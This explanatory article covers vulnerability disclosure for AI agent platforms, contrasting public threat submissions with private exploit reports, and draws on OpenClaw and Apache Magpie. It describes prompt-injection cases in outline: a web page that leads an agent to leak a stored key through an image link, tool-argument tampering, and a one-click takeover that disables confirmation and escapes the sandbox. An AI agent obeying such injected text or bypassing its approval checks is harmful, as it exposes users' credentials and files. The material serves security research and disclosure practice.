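# Vulnerability disclosure for AI systems: threat-model submissions and live exploit reports

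## What gets reported about AI software, and to whom

Vulnerability disclosure means telling a product's makers, and eventually its users, about a security problem in it. Academics, paid bug hunters and ordinary users all do this for AI software, and some now use AI tools to find the problems. They send threat submissions and live exploit reports. A threat submission describes how someone could attack a system's design, without claiming that the attack works today. A live exploit report shows that someone can exploit a current version, usually with steps to reproduce the fault. The difference matters most when someone submits one, because a project may want threat submissions posted publicly but live exploit reports sent privately to a few people.

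### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from older software. A weakness is a type of mistake, such as failing to check input before acting on it. MITRE, the US non-profit that keeps the standard catalogue of such mistakes, describes a weakness in its *CWE Glossary* as a condition that "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a particular product that can be exploited to do harm. The rules govern CVEs, the public identifiers that each name one vulnerability. The bodies that issue CVEs may not accept or refuse a case solely because the product is AI.

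*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, which may be no more than proof that the vulnerability exists. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. Code or steps that trigger a reported fault are called a reproducer, or proof of concept. A threat is a possible attack, with somebody who might try it and something worth taking. It requires no exploit or reproducer, and it may not match any vulnerability in the product as it ships.

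CERT/CC and the CVE Program both describe a vulnerability as something that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". As MITRE observes, the policy generally exists only in the code or in the programmer's assumptions, so a reporter and a maintainer can disagree about whether anything went wrong. A threat model puts the policy in writing by stating what the system protects, from whom, and what it does not guarantee. It usually marks trust boundaries, which data or commands from a less trusted party should not cross unchecked. CERT/CC expects many early threat models for AI to be too optimistic, as it found with internet-connected household devices.

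A live exploit report means that a vulnerability can be exploited now, but does not necessarily mean that attackers are exploiting it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. To list a vulnerability, CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission, or tried to. A failed attempt against a decoy machine counts, but scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not. CISA adds that publishing a proof of concept can make an attack more likely.

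Reporting duties under European law depend on the same distinction. Ruohonen and Timmers (2024), in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, note that the EU's act requires actively exploited vulnerabilities to be reported. The manufacturer has 24 hours to notify a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to *Actively exploited vulnerability*, an unofficial guide to the act. This deadline does not yet apply if the manufacturer has received a reproducer but has no sign of an attacker.

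### From private report to public record

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it and agreeing with them when to publish. In the original edition of the CERT guide, Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) explained that telling the public about a problem without offering a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy exists. They also called disclosure a "wicked problem" with no optimal formula, and real cases often depart from the ideal sequence below.

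The reporter first identifies the product's maintainer and writes to them privately. The maintainer then acknowledges the message. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by CISA and four other security bodies, suggests acknowledging reports within two to three business days. It also advises against sending reports through customer support, where staff may overlook them or accidentally disclose them.

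The maintainer next tries to reproduce the fault by following the reporter's steps on the version in question. If the fault does not appear, the maintainer can ask for more information or close the report. If it does, the maintainer judges how serious it is, starts on a fix and tells the reporter roughly when to expect it. The category under which a project accepts or closes a report is called the report's disposition. The reporter may test the patch before release, which is useful because reporters often know ways around a repair that a maintainer without a security background would miss.

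All of this happens under embargo, an agreed period of secrecy. CISA and its partners are wary of long embargoes because attackers may find the same vulnerability independently, and each additional person who knows about it could leak it. CERT/CC considers evidence of ongoing attacks a strong reason to disclose the vulnerability earlier.

Towards the end of the embargo, the reporter and the vendor each draft a security advisory, a notice of what is wrong and what users should do, and exchange drafts for comment. One of them obtains a CVE identifier, unless the vendor is authorized to issue its own. The vendor may give the patch privately to companies that build on the product. The patch and the advisories come out on the agreed day. The CVE record follows, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score. Users still have to install the patch, which can take a long time when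 they run the software on their own machines.

In *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities*, GitHub considers it acceptable for a reporter to publish a vulnerability if the maintainer hasn't responded after some time or asks for too long a wait. CERT/CC recommends sending the vendor a draft of the advisory before publishing.

### Channels and their readers

A project can offer several ways in, and they differ mainly in who sees the report when it arrives.

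| Channel | Who can read a new report |
|---|---|
| Public issue on the project's tracker | Everyone, at once |
| Private advisory form | The reporter, the project's administrators and security managers, and collaborators they invite |
| Security mailbox | Whoever the project has put on the list, which the sender usually cannot see |
| Bug bounty programme | The vendor's security staff and, if another company hosts the programme, usually that company's reviewers |
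| Outside coordinator | The coordinator's analysts, then the vendors they contact |

While a vulnerability is still secret, the one proper use of a public issue is to ask for a security contact when the project lists none. GitHub suggests opening such an issue without including anything about the bug.

The private form works well for live exploit reports but poorly for threat submissions. According to GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*, a reporter must by default supply a summary, details, a proof of concept and a statement of impact. Someone with only a design concern has no proof of concept to give. The form also has an optional box for declaring AI assistance. To prevent spam, GitHub limits each project by default to ten such reports in 24 hours from all reporters combined, but maintainers can change this limit.

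Maintainers can accept a report as a draft advisory, close it or ask the reporter questions. GitHub's *Managing privately reported security vulnerabilities* describes confidential comments in which they can confer without the reporter seeing. Accepting a report does not publish it. Once the advisory is published, anyone can read its current text, but only collaborators can see the conversation behind it, as GitHub's *Repository security advisories* explains. Outsiders therefore seldom learn how the project reached its conclusions.

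*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. Another 16% had a disclosure programme without payment, and 8% offered only an address or similar contact. The remaining 36% had no public channel for reports.

CERT/CC, an outside coordinator, takes cases in which several vendors share a problem or in which the reporter and vendor disagree about whether the problem is real. It may test the claim itself. CISA also coordinates disclosures. Its Gold Eagle service collects reports that people produced with AI, checks them and removes duplicates, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert on the law firm Wiley's site.

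### Why agent platforms strain the categories

An agent platform is software that lets a language model run tools, hold credentials and act for a user. Suppose the user asks for a summary of a web page. The platform fetches the page and gives the model its text along with the user's request. The model replies with an answer or a tool call, and the platform runs any tool call with the user's permissions.

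In most software, a flaw that lets a stranger run commands on someone's machine is among the most serious. People install agent platforms to run commands, so showing that a command ran proves little. The dispute is instead over whose command it was and whether the vendor had promised to block it. Piao and colleagues found seven vendors that excluded some AI reports because they considered the "attack" expected model behaviour.

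AI software is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows text it reads as data as if it were an instruction. This resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile input ends up inside a database command. MITRE can trace SQL injection to a check that lets dangerous characters through, and a developer can repair that check. But there is no list of dangerous characters for prompt injection, since any ordinary sentence might work as an attack. A project can limit what an injected agent is able to do and still be unable to identify the line of code at fault. Vendors differ on whether to accept reports of prompt injection. Of the 14 policies that mentioned it in the study by Piao and colleagues, ten accepted such reports and four did not.

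CVD also largely assumes that a reported flaw can be reproduced, but a language model can respond differently to the same page on different runs. Suppose a hostile page succeeds one time in ten. A maintainer who tries it three times has a 73% chance of never seeing it work and may close the report in good faith, yet if a thousand users' agents read the page, about a hundred will follow its instructions. Knowing the platform's version number may not be enough to reproduce the attack either, because the user can often choose which model the platform runs, and the model's supplier can change it. Five vendors in the same study gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding reports. This is understandable for a team short of time, but failing to reproduce an attack is weak evidence that users are safe.

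It can be hard even to know whom to tell. CERT/CC once published a notice that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks, can be fooled by specially altered inputs. CERT/CC could not identify a vendor, because the inventors of gradient descent had deployed nothing and nobody had a list of the products that used it. The problem is milder for an agent platform, where one party supplies the model, another the platform, and perhaps a third the tool that leaked.

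### Two submissions about one platform

A hypothetical agent platform, version 2.3, reads web pages, opens the user's files and stores keys to the user's other accounts. Its makers promise that the agent will ask for approval before sending a stored key anywhere.

In Submission A, a paragraph of prose, the sender argues that a hostile web page could carry instructions addressed to the agent, and that an agent that can open files and contact outside servers might follow them and leak the user's files. The sender suggests asking for approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar address.

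Submission B includes the page itself. On version 2.3 with default settings, the sender asks the agent to summarise the page. The agent writes a reply containing an image link whose address includes the stored key. When the platform loads the image, it sends the key to the sender's test server. No approval prompt appears. The sender names the model, attaches logs and reports success in eight out of ten runs.

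The maintainer learns from submission A about a route that the threat model ought to cover, and perhaps about a missing safeguard. The maintainer has nothing to reproduce and no particular fault to patch, and the solution may be a redesign that takes months. Submission B shows that the approval check covers the agent's own requests but not the images that the platform loads. The maintainer can fix that, keep the page as a test for later versions, and issue an advisory with a CVE.

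An attacker gains little from submission A because the general idea is already public. In February 2026, for example, MITRE (2026) described how researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious web page to take control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. The attacker would still have to write a working page and find a way past the approval check. Submission B includes both, so someone could replace the address of the test server and have a working attack on every copy of version 2.3, including those whose owners are slow to update after the fix.

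The line between the two kinds of submission is less firm than the example makes it look. If submission A had added that the approval check ignores images, it would still contain no exploit, but a competent reader could probably build one the same day. Submission B is a proof of concept that doesn't show anyone has lost a key, and it would not qualify for CISA's catalogue.

### Four positions on handling reports

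People who maintain and study AI software disagree about how to handle threat submissions and exploit reports. One position is that threat submissions should be public and live exploit reports private. OpenClaw's *Contributing to the threat model* follows this division, directing threats to a public documentation issue and vulnerabilities to separate reporting instructions or a security mailbox. A second position is that a project's written threat model should decide what counts as a vulnerability, so a maintainer may close a report about a protection the project never promised. A third is that coordinated disclosure should extend to flaws, meaning unexpected model behaviour outside a system's intended scope, whether or not it is a security vulnerability. A fourth is that projects should handle bugs found with AI in public, because other people with the same tools will soon find them too.

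## Position one: threats in public, exploits in private

OpenClaw is a good test of this position because its maintainers have written instructions for both kinds of submission. People install the platform on their own computers and give it orders through chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. It launched in November 2025 and grew quickly, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. By February 2026 it had a public threat model, a guide for contributing to it, and a separate private channel for reporting exploits.

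### From a description to a threat ID

OpenClaw asks contributors to submit threats by opening a public issue that describes the attack scenario in their own words, and says they need no background in security. They can add how someone could exploit the scenario, which components it affects, how severe it seems, and links to research or known cases. They can also suggest a mitigation for an existing threat or propose an attack chain, which combines several threats into one attack. OpenClaw asks for specific mitigations, such as a limit of ten messages a minute from each sender at the gateway, the component that authenticates and routes messages.

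OpenClaw's maintainers commit to an initial review of each new submission within 48 hours. They then verify that the attack is feasible, map it to MITRE ATLAS, and give it an ID and a risk level. After checking the formatting, they merge the submission into the published threat model. OpenClaw sets no deadline for the later steps.

ATLAS is MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques, such as indirect prompt injection, under the tactics they serve, such as gaining access or stealing data. A maintainer can use these shared names to compare a threat to OpenClaw with attacks on other products. OpenClaw's threat IDs use eight categories, which run roughly from an attacker's reconnaissance to the resulting damage. T-EXEC-003, for example, is the third threat in the execution category.

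T-EXEC-003, in OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, describes "tool argument injection", in which an attacker uses prompt injection to change the values that the agent passes to a tool. For instance, if a user asks the agent to email a file to a colleague, a crafted message in the same chat might get it to use the attacker's address instead. OpenClaw already asks the user before running dangerous commands, but the maintainers consider the remaining risk high because this defence "relies on user judgment". They recommend validating the arguments and using parameterized tool calls, in which the model fills in set fields and cannot rewrite the command around them. The full entry contains no malicious prompt and names no vulnerable version.

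Risk levels combine likelihood and impact. Under the guide, a threat with critical impact is a critical risk if its likelihood is high and a high risk if its likelihood is medium. Maintainers do not apply this rule mechanically. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* assigns medium likelihood and critical impact to both credential theft through a malicious skill (a downloadable extension) and an attacker running commands on the user's machine, but it rates the first threat critical and the second high.

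Including a threat in the threat model does not guarantee a fix either. The model lists 22 threats, but its risk matrix ranks only 13. T-EXEC-003 is missing from both the matrix and the summary of recommendations, even though its remaining risk is rated high in its own entry. Other threats have led to planned or finished work. For example, the summary lists per-sender rate limiting as a short-term task and a sender authentication measure as already in the core software, though some chat services have yet to adopt it.

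### The private route and the missing warning

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026), as revised on 8 February, directed people reporting exploits to the project's Trust page, which explains which repository to report to and how. The maintainers asked for reproduction steps, an impact assessment and, if possible, a minimal proof of concept. The same revision introduced the guide to contributing threats.

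The Trust site also displayed the threat model, according to the README that OpenClaw (2026) wrote for its "trust" repository. In *This is how we build trust*, a post in an online community, an enthusiastic user attributed the sentence "Nothing is out of scope" to the Trust page, but OpenClaw now keeps a written list of exclusions.

The guide changed during 2026, both in where it sent threats and in how it warned people against posting live vulnerabilities there.

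| Version of the guide | Where to post a threat | Warning about live vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2026 | An issue on the trust repository | In bold, below the list of helpful details |
| Release 2026.6.9 | An issue on the trust repository | In bold, below the list of helpful details |
| 9 July 2026 | An issue on the trust repository | In a note at the top |
| 28 November 2026 | A "documentation issue" | Absent |

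In its guide of 31 May, OpenClaw warned in bold that the process was for adding to the threat model, not for reporting live vulnerabilities. OpenClaw shipped the same wording with release 2026.6.9. By 9 July, it had shortened the guide and moved the warning to the top.

The warning's absence in November is less certain than the table suggests. The stored copy from that date is also missing the links under its "Resources" heading, so the warning may have been lost in copying and still have been in the guide. The contact details at the bottom still direct reports of security vulnerabilities to the Trust page or the mailbox. If the maintainers did remove the warning, the guide now first mentions the private route well after it invites submitters to explain how an attack could be exploited.

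The new destination probably also has more readers. Two days after OpenClaw created the trust repository, it had three stars, two open issues and no watchers. Documentation issues most likely belong in the main code repository, because OpenClaw's *Security Policy* for the repository that publishes its documentation directs reports of errors in the source text there. More readers help with a threat submission, but they make an exploit posted by mistake more dangerous.

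### The case for the split

The maintainers of an agent platform cannot know all the ways people use it, so their threat model may miss some dangers. Users connect OpenClaw to different chat services, tools and accounts, and someone who runs it for an office may notice a danger that never arises on the maintainers' laptops. Publishing the threat model lets that person see what is missing and lets others improve on any proposed defence.

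Outsiders have also contributed in this way without using OpenClaw's form. The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw threat model MAESTRO framework analysis* analyzes the platform with a different framework and links its findings to particular source files. MITRE studied four incidents between 25 January and 3 February 2026 and identified seven techniques new to ATLAS. In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, which gave access to credentials for connected services. In another, researchers demonstrated an attack with a poisoned skill that was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour.

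MITRE concluded that the most dangerous exploits of such platforms may come from abuses of trust, configuration and autonomy as well as from low-level bugs. This is a strong reason to welcome threat submissions, because a project that accepted only reproducible bugs could miss an open control panel or an over-trusted skill, which may involve no faulty code. Comparing incidents also helps set priorities. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, reports that the team used its mapping to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A defence against one of those could block several attacks.

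There is less evidence that OpenClaw's own public process attracts this kind of help. In its blog post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw credits openness with making the platform safer quickly. But the post doesn't separate the effect of the threat submissions from the effects of open code, outside companies' engineers and private reports.

Timing is a better argument for the split. A threat description remains useful after publication because it describes a way to attack the design, and the design usually outlasts any one version. Someone who reads about T-EXEC-003 can withhold risky tools from an agent the same day, without waiting for a patch. A reproducer mainly helps whoever is writing the fix, and other well-meaning readers gain little from it until the fix is out.

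Suppose a fix takes ten days and a user installs it twenty days later. If the reporter publishes the reproducer on the first day, attackers have thirty days to use it against that user. A private report removes the first ten days, provided that nobody leaks the flaw or finds it independently. The user is still exposed for the other twenty, when attackers can study the patch and the advisory.

Keeping an exploit private also withholds less from the public than it might seem, because most of the knowledge comes out later. In late January 2026, researchers at the security company DepthFirst found a flaw that let a malicious website take over OpenClaw after one click. The University of Toronto notes that OpenClaw patched it in version 2026.1.29, shortly before the first public account on 3 February. Six days later, MITRE published the attack as a case study that people building other agents could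 use.

Outside coordination can end the same way. Zero Day Initiative's *OpenClaw Canvas Path Traversal Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that let a logged-in attacker read files through a badly checked path, and reports that OpenClaw had issued an update. Once there are enough advisories, researchers can look for patterns. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) classified 470 OpenClaw advisories by the part of the system affected and the kind of trust violated. Their classification, drawn from reports of particular vulnerabilities, is close to what a threat model needs.

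One advisory shows how a public threat and a private exploit can concern the same weakness. According to GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), published on 2 July, affected versions of OpenClaw could send the gateway's credentials to a model-supplied address on the user's own machine. This looks like a case of T-EXEC-003, a threat ID that OpenClaw's guide was already using in May. An attacker would have learned from the threat entry that tool arguments were worth tampering with. The advisory identifies the feature and the argument, details that are far more useful to an attacker and were worth withholding until users could protect themselves. But it doesn't cite the threat ID, so someone following T-EXEC-003 would not learn from it that an actual vulnerability had been found.

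### What happens to an exploit on a public tracker

When someone opens an issue on GitHub, the site notifies the people watching that repository, and many of them receive the text by email. A maintainer who spots a working exploit a minute later can edit or delete the issue but cannot recall the emails. GitHub also keeps earlier versions of an edited issue, which readers can open until someone with permission deletes them.

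Other sites also copy what appears on GitHub. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, copied the README of OpenClaw's trust repository on 8 February 2026 and was still displaying it about four months later. That copy was harmless, but the maintainers would have no more control over an outside copy of an exploit, and they might never learn that it existed.

Maintainers also cannot choose who reads a public issue, as they can with a private advisory. Sapience-AI's *Security Policy*, written for a small OpenClaw add-on, bans public vulnerability reports on the grounds that the whole internet can see an issue before a fix is available.

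Even a careful response can reveal a vulnerability. If an issue about file permissions disappears and a maintainer rewrites the permissions code that evening, a regular reader may guess why. Apache Magpie (2026) is a framework of AI agent skills that helps open-source projects handle security reports and other work. Its threat model includes a "hostile public contributor" who studies public fixes and issues for clues to a vulnerability still under embargo. Magpie therefore keeps words such as "security" and "exploit" out of the public description of a fix until the advisory appears. Its maintainers accept that a narrow patch may still reveal the bug to anyone who reads the code, and they try to keep the embargo short.

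### When a threat turns out to work

Position one is easy to follow only when a submission is clearly a threat model or clearly an exploit report. Many submissions mix the two, and OpenClaw's instructions make this likely. The guide encourages people to explain how a scenario "could be exploited", and the earlier version said a short narrative of how an attack unfolds in practice was worth more than a formal template. A conscientious contributor may therefore write an exploit by following the instructions.

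The one-click flaw shows how easily this could happen. In MITRE's account, a victim opens a crafted link, the web page connects to the OpenClaw gateway on the victim's machine, and the attacker changes the agent's configuration. The attacker can then turn off user confirmation, escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer itself. If the guide had existed in January, someone could have submitted those steps as an attack chain. The submission would have met OpenClaw's request for a short narrative, and a skilled reader might have needed little else to build the attack.

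Sometimes an attacker needs only the description of a threat. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that the permissions on OpenClaw's default data directory may let other users of the same computer read its conversation logs and session data. Those users could try this by opening the folder, so there is no reproducer to withhold. Publication still seems right, even though the attack may work today, because owners can learn from the warning exactly which permissions to change and protect themselves at once. It may be better to judge a mixed submission by what readers can do with it before a fix exists than by its form.

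OpenClaw submitters must judge whether their scenario is exploitable before choosing where to post it. They are often badly placed to do so, since the guide welcomes people without security experience. Someone who has only imagined an attack may, in good faith, post it publicly as a threat. A maintainer may then take up to two days to look at it, and if the attack works, it will have been public all that time.

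The review can increase the risk. A maintainer who verifies that an attack is feasible by running it on the current version turns the threat submission into a live exploit report. If the maintainer then confirms on the public issue that the attack works, attackers no longer have to test it themselves. Even a "critical" label might encourage them, although OpenClaw also gives that label to general threats with no exploit attached.

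A severity label has a different meaning in the private process. In OpenClaw's *Incident response*, severity depends largely on whether somebody has demonstrated a way across a trust boundary, and a gap without such a demonstration is rated low. But the threat model rates the risk of bypassing command approval as high on likelihood and impact alone. A maintainer who moves a submission from one process to the other therefore has to reassess its severity.

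According to its incident page, OpenClaw accepts security signals from public issues "when reports are not sensitive" and acknowledges sensitive reports privately. But the page has no rule for a public issue that becomes sensitive during review, leaving open who should move it, whether to delete the original, and what to tell people who have already read it. The stricter policy for OpenClaw's documentation repository bars exploit details from public reports. If that rule applied to threat submissions, contributors would still have to decide how much explanation amounts to an exploit.

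Other AI projects have dealt with parts of the problem:

- Apache Magpie comes closest to a transfer rule. Its tools include one for importing a security issue from a pull request, which is a proposed code change that is often public. The import creates a private record, but the threat model sets no rule for what then happens to the public original. Magpie does treat leaks of this kind as faults in its own software. When its maintainers tested the threat model against past problems, they counted four cases of embargoed information or wording in public places as valid findings or worthwhile hardening.
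- ClawHub's *Security* covers the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, and asks for private advisories about flaws in the marketplace itself. ClawHub does not publish these flaws by default because it runs as a hosted service. Its operators can repair the service for everyone at once, so users have less need of an advisory telling them to update. Researchers may lose the public record that makes later study possible.
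- OpenSoul, another agent project, reuses OpenClaw's guide almost word for word, including the public repository for threats and the warning against live vulnerabilities. It has also inherited the invitation to describe how an attack could be exploited.

OpenClawAudit checks OpenClaw installations for weaknesses. Its *Security Policy* has separate headings for vulnerabilities in the tool and new attack vectors against the systems it checks. This helps a reporter decide who is responsible for a problem, but it doesn't settle whether a new attack vector is safe to discuss in public.

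A simple rule could govern when a report moves from public to private. Maintainers would test a publicly reported threat without commenting on the result. If the attack worked, they would open a private advisory, remove the operational details from the public issue and ask the submitter to continue in private. They would also assume that somebody had already copied the details, so hiding the issue would not restore the embargo. A long silence would then mainly keep the information from the users at risk, who might need a warning or a temporary workaround before the patch was ready.

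Submitters who are unsure are safer reporting privately first, because a maintainer can publish a harmless threat later but cannot withdraw an exploit that people have already read. This would add to the workload of OpenClaw's maintainers, who had already received more than 1,300 private advisories by the end of April 2026. The security mailbox, unlike GitHub's form, does not require a proof of concept, so a submitter could use it to ask whether a scenario is safe to post before writing out the steps.

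## Position two: a written threat model decides what counts

On the second position, a report describes a vulnerability only if the attack breaks a promise the project has made in writing. This is stricter than the definitions of CERT/CC and the CVE Program, which also cover implicit policies. When it writes its threat model, the project tries to settle what the software is meant to prevent, and it then judges reports against that text.

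The threat model's wording can determine whether a report counts as a vulnerability. Submission B, the web page that extracted a stored key, demonstrates a vulnerability because the platform's makers had promised an approval prompt. If they had instead warned that a hostile page might extract any key the agent can read, a maintainer could close the same report, even though the attacker would still get the key.

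The case for using a written threat model is mostly practical. It lets maintainers separate faults they can repair from objections to the product itself. Users are warned about what the project won't protect, and reporters can hold the maintainers to their written promises.

### One trusted operator

OpenClaw sets out its security promises in SECURITY.md, a policy file in its code repository. They assume that anyone who has logged in to a gateway is a trusted operator of it. The maintainers therefore consider it expected behaviour if two colleagues who share a gateway can read each other's chat history. Session identifiers only determine where a message goes. OpenClaw recommends one user per machine, with one gateway for that user, and tells people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways.

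OpenClaw's written threat model excludes many kinds of report. Plugins run with the same privileges as OpenClaw, so showing that a plugin can execute code does not demonstrate a vulnerability. The agent keeps its memory in plain files on the user's machine, and the maintainers treat anyone who can edit those files as already trusted. They also reject reports that show only that a setting with "dangerous" in its name weakens security when an operator turns it on.

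An earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation described a "single-user, personal-assistant model". As of September 2026, its *Security trust model* supports either a single operator or "a mutually trusting team" on each gateway. Teams can give their members different roles, but OpenClaw calls these roles guardrails for collaboration and doesn't promise that they will isolate hostile users from one another.

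Under the September text, a documented default can also rule out a report. OpenClaw relies on user approval to limit tampering with tool arguments (T-EXEC-003). But for a single trusted operator, it now runs commands on the host without asking by default, which it calls "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". A report showing only that no prompt appeared therefore doesn't count as a vulnerability report.

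Convenience explains some of these choices. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), the maintainers recall tightening restrictions on the agent's workspace and getting complaints from users. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, says it is hard to balance convenience and safety in the defaults.

### When prompt injection counts

An earlier version of OpenClaw's policy listed "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope without qualification. The maintainers later narrowed the exclusion to attacks that don't cross a boundary. The boundaries they recognise are authentication, tool policy, sandboxing, command approval, and trust in the host and its configuration. They assume that hostile text can manipulate the model, so they don't count manipulation alone as a vulnerability.

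Suppose an email contains instructions for the agent to forward the user's tax return to a stranger. If the user has let the agent read the return and send mail without asking, the agent has used only the permissions it was given, and OpenClaw would probably close the report. If the user has confined the agent to a sandbox that excludes the return, and the same email gets the agent to read it anyway, the report would describe a vulnerability.

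At least one serious report has qualified under the narrower rule. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) concerns a tool that lets the agent change the gateway's settings. OpenClaw protected the sensitive settings with a hand-written list of forbidden changes, but the list fell behind as developers added settings. A model influenced by injected text could change how commands ran or where credentials went, and the changes survived a restart. In version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw replaced the list with a short list of permitted changes and blocked everything else.

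Only the gateway's owner can use that tool, which might have justified a lower severity. The maintainers kept it at high because their written security model treats the agent as untrusted and because the guard was the explicit boundary between the agent and the operator.

### The acceptance gate

OpenClaw expects the reporter to show that a report fits the policy. For the fastest triage, OpenClaw asks for:

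- the exact file, function and lines at fault in a current revision;
- the version tested;
- a proof of concept that works on the latest release or the main branch;
- demonstrated impact tied to a documented trust boundary;
- for an exposed secret, proof that it belongs to OpenClaw or opens its systems;
- a statement that the attack doesn't depend on hostile operators sharing a gateway;
- an explanation of why none of the exclusions applies.

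Maintainers may close a report that misses these requirements. They also give lower priority to reports without reproduction steps, demonstrated impact and advice on a fix, and they cite the volume of findings from AI scanners as the reason.

GitLab Advisory Database's *Mutating internal /allowlist chat commands missed operator.admin scope enforcement* (2026) reproduces a March 2026 report that met OpenClaw's requirements. The bug let someone with permission to write messages, but without administrator rights, change the list of people from whom the agent accepts messages. The reporter cited the faulty lines, tested a release no more than about a day old, and distinguished the bug from three earlier advisories. In a separate section, the reporter argued that none of OpenClaw's exclusions applied.

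The reporter had to address the trusted-operator rule because the attacker had already logged in. The reporter pointed out that comparable commands required administrator rights, so OpenClaw had set a boundary but failed to enforce it in one place. OpenClaw fixed the bug in version 2026.3.24.

Few users could write such a report. Someone who sees a private key appear in the wrong chat may have found a real vulnerability without knowing which function caused it or which trust boundary it crossed. OpenClaw offers a mailbox to people who are unsure where to report, but their reports must meet the same requirements, and an overworked maintainer may not have time to fill in the missing details.

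### What became of 1,309 reports

OpenClaw counted 1,309 security advisories on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026, about twelve a day. The maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. The other 28 were in neither group.

| Severity rating | Received | Published | Closed as invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 (13%) | 95 (87%) |
| All others | 1,200 | 521 (43%) | 651 (54%) |
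| Total | 1,309 | 535 (41%) | 746 (57%) |

So a critical rating was a poor guide to importance. Steinberger blames the incentives, since a CVE against such a well-known project helps a researcher's career. Typical false alarms included "plugins execute code" and reports that someone who already has the access token can do harm with it. He says the project needed "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox", and that maintainers can cite SECURITY.md when they close such reports.

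The figures show how reports fared against OpenClaw's own standard, and critics of this position object to vendors setting the standard themselves. OpenClaw doesn't say how many of the closed reports were duplicates, and outsiders can't read the closed drafts to check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool and library for transferring data, publish every report once they have handled it, including those they reject.

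Some outside evidence suggests that OpenClaw receives many weak reports. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines 358 issues with a security label from OpenClaw's public repository. Two annotators read each issue and a third settled disagreements. They kept 180, about half, as concrete security concerns, even though the researchers did not require proof that an attack worked. Because these issues were public, the result doesn't confirm OpenClaw's decisions on private reports, but it makes a high rejection rate more believable.

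Professional reviewers seem to waste far less of the maintainers' time. The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none critical, across 27 private advisories, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026).

The 535 published advisories deserve as much attention as the rejections, because they amount to almost five a day. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit et al., 2026) traces 121 of its 470 advisories to the gateway's network interface, 119 to the handling of incoming messages, and 77 to the rules on which commands the agent may run. Many of the faults in the command rules arose because OpenClaw checked commands by their text, which attackers could disguise with a line break, an abbreviated option or an environment variable. A maintainer who patched each disguise would fix valid reports one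 at a time but leave in place the design that produced them.

Some risks to users produce no valid report. Akhond and colleagues also studied 162 Reddit posts, one of which described an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, credentials in plain text and poor logging. OpenClaw excludes both exposure to the public internet and commands that run on the host because the sandbox is off, even though the owner of that machine could lose everything on it.

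### Apache Magpie's nine questions

OpenClaw's maintainers decide case by case whether an exclusion applies. Apache Magpie has turned this decision into a procedure, so two people following it independently can expect to reach the same answer.

Magpie's threat model follows a rubric from Alpha-Omega, an initiative that funds security work on open-source software. The rubric sets out the sections a threat model should contain, including trust boundaries, inputs, assumed attackers, promises and disclaimers. It also lists a few terms for the symptoms of a broken promise, such as "info-leak" and "wrong-output". Magpie's maintainers dropped the terms for memory errors, which don't suit a framework made of prompts and command-line tools. They added others, such as "unapproved-action" for a change the user never authorised.

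The resulting document lists 36 properties that Magpie claims and 17 that it disclaims. Each entry is tagged with its origin. A maintainer can close a report only by citing existing project documentation or a maintainer's recorded statement. An assumption or an inference from the code is grounds only for referring the report to someone senior. Without this rule, a maintainer could reject a report by citing a limit that nobody had agreed to.

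To triage a report, a maintainer identifies the affected component, the inputs the attacker controls, and the abilities the attacker needs. The maintainer then asks nine questions in order and stops at the first match.

| Step | Does the report involve... | Disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an exact match with a known false alarm? | KNOWN-NON-FINDING |
| 2 | a component that Magpie doesn't support? | OUT-OF-MODEL: unsupported-component |
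| 3 | a configuration that Magpie doesn't support? | OUT-OF-MODEL: non-default-build |
| 4 | a dependency that fails although Magpie uses it as documented? | OUT-OF-MODEL: dependency-contract |
| 5 | an attacker who controls an input that Magpie trusts? | OUT-OF-MODEL: trusted-input |
| 6 | an attacker with abilities that the model excludes? | OUT-OF-MODEL: adversary-not-in-scope |
| 7 | a property that Magpie disclaims? | BY-DESIGN: property-disclaimed |
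| 8 | a violation of a property that Magpie claims? | VALID, or VALID-HARDENING for misuse that is easy to prevent |
| 9 | none of the above? | MODEL-GAP |

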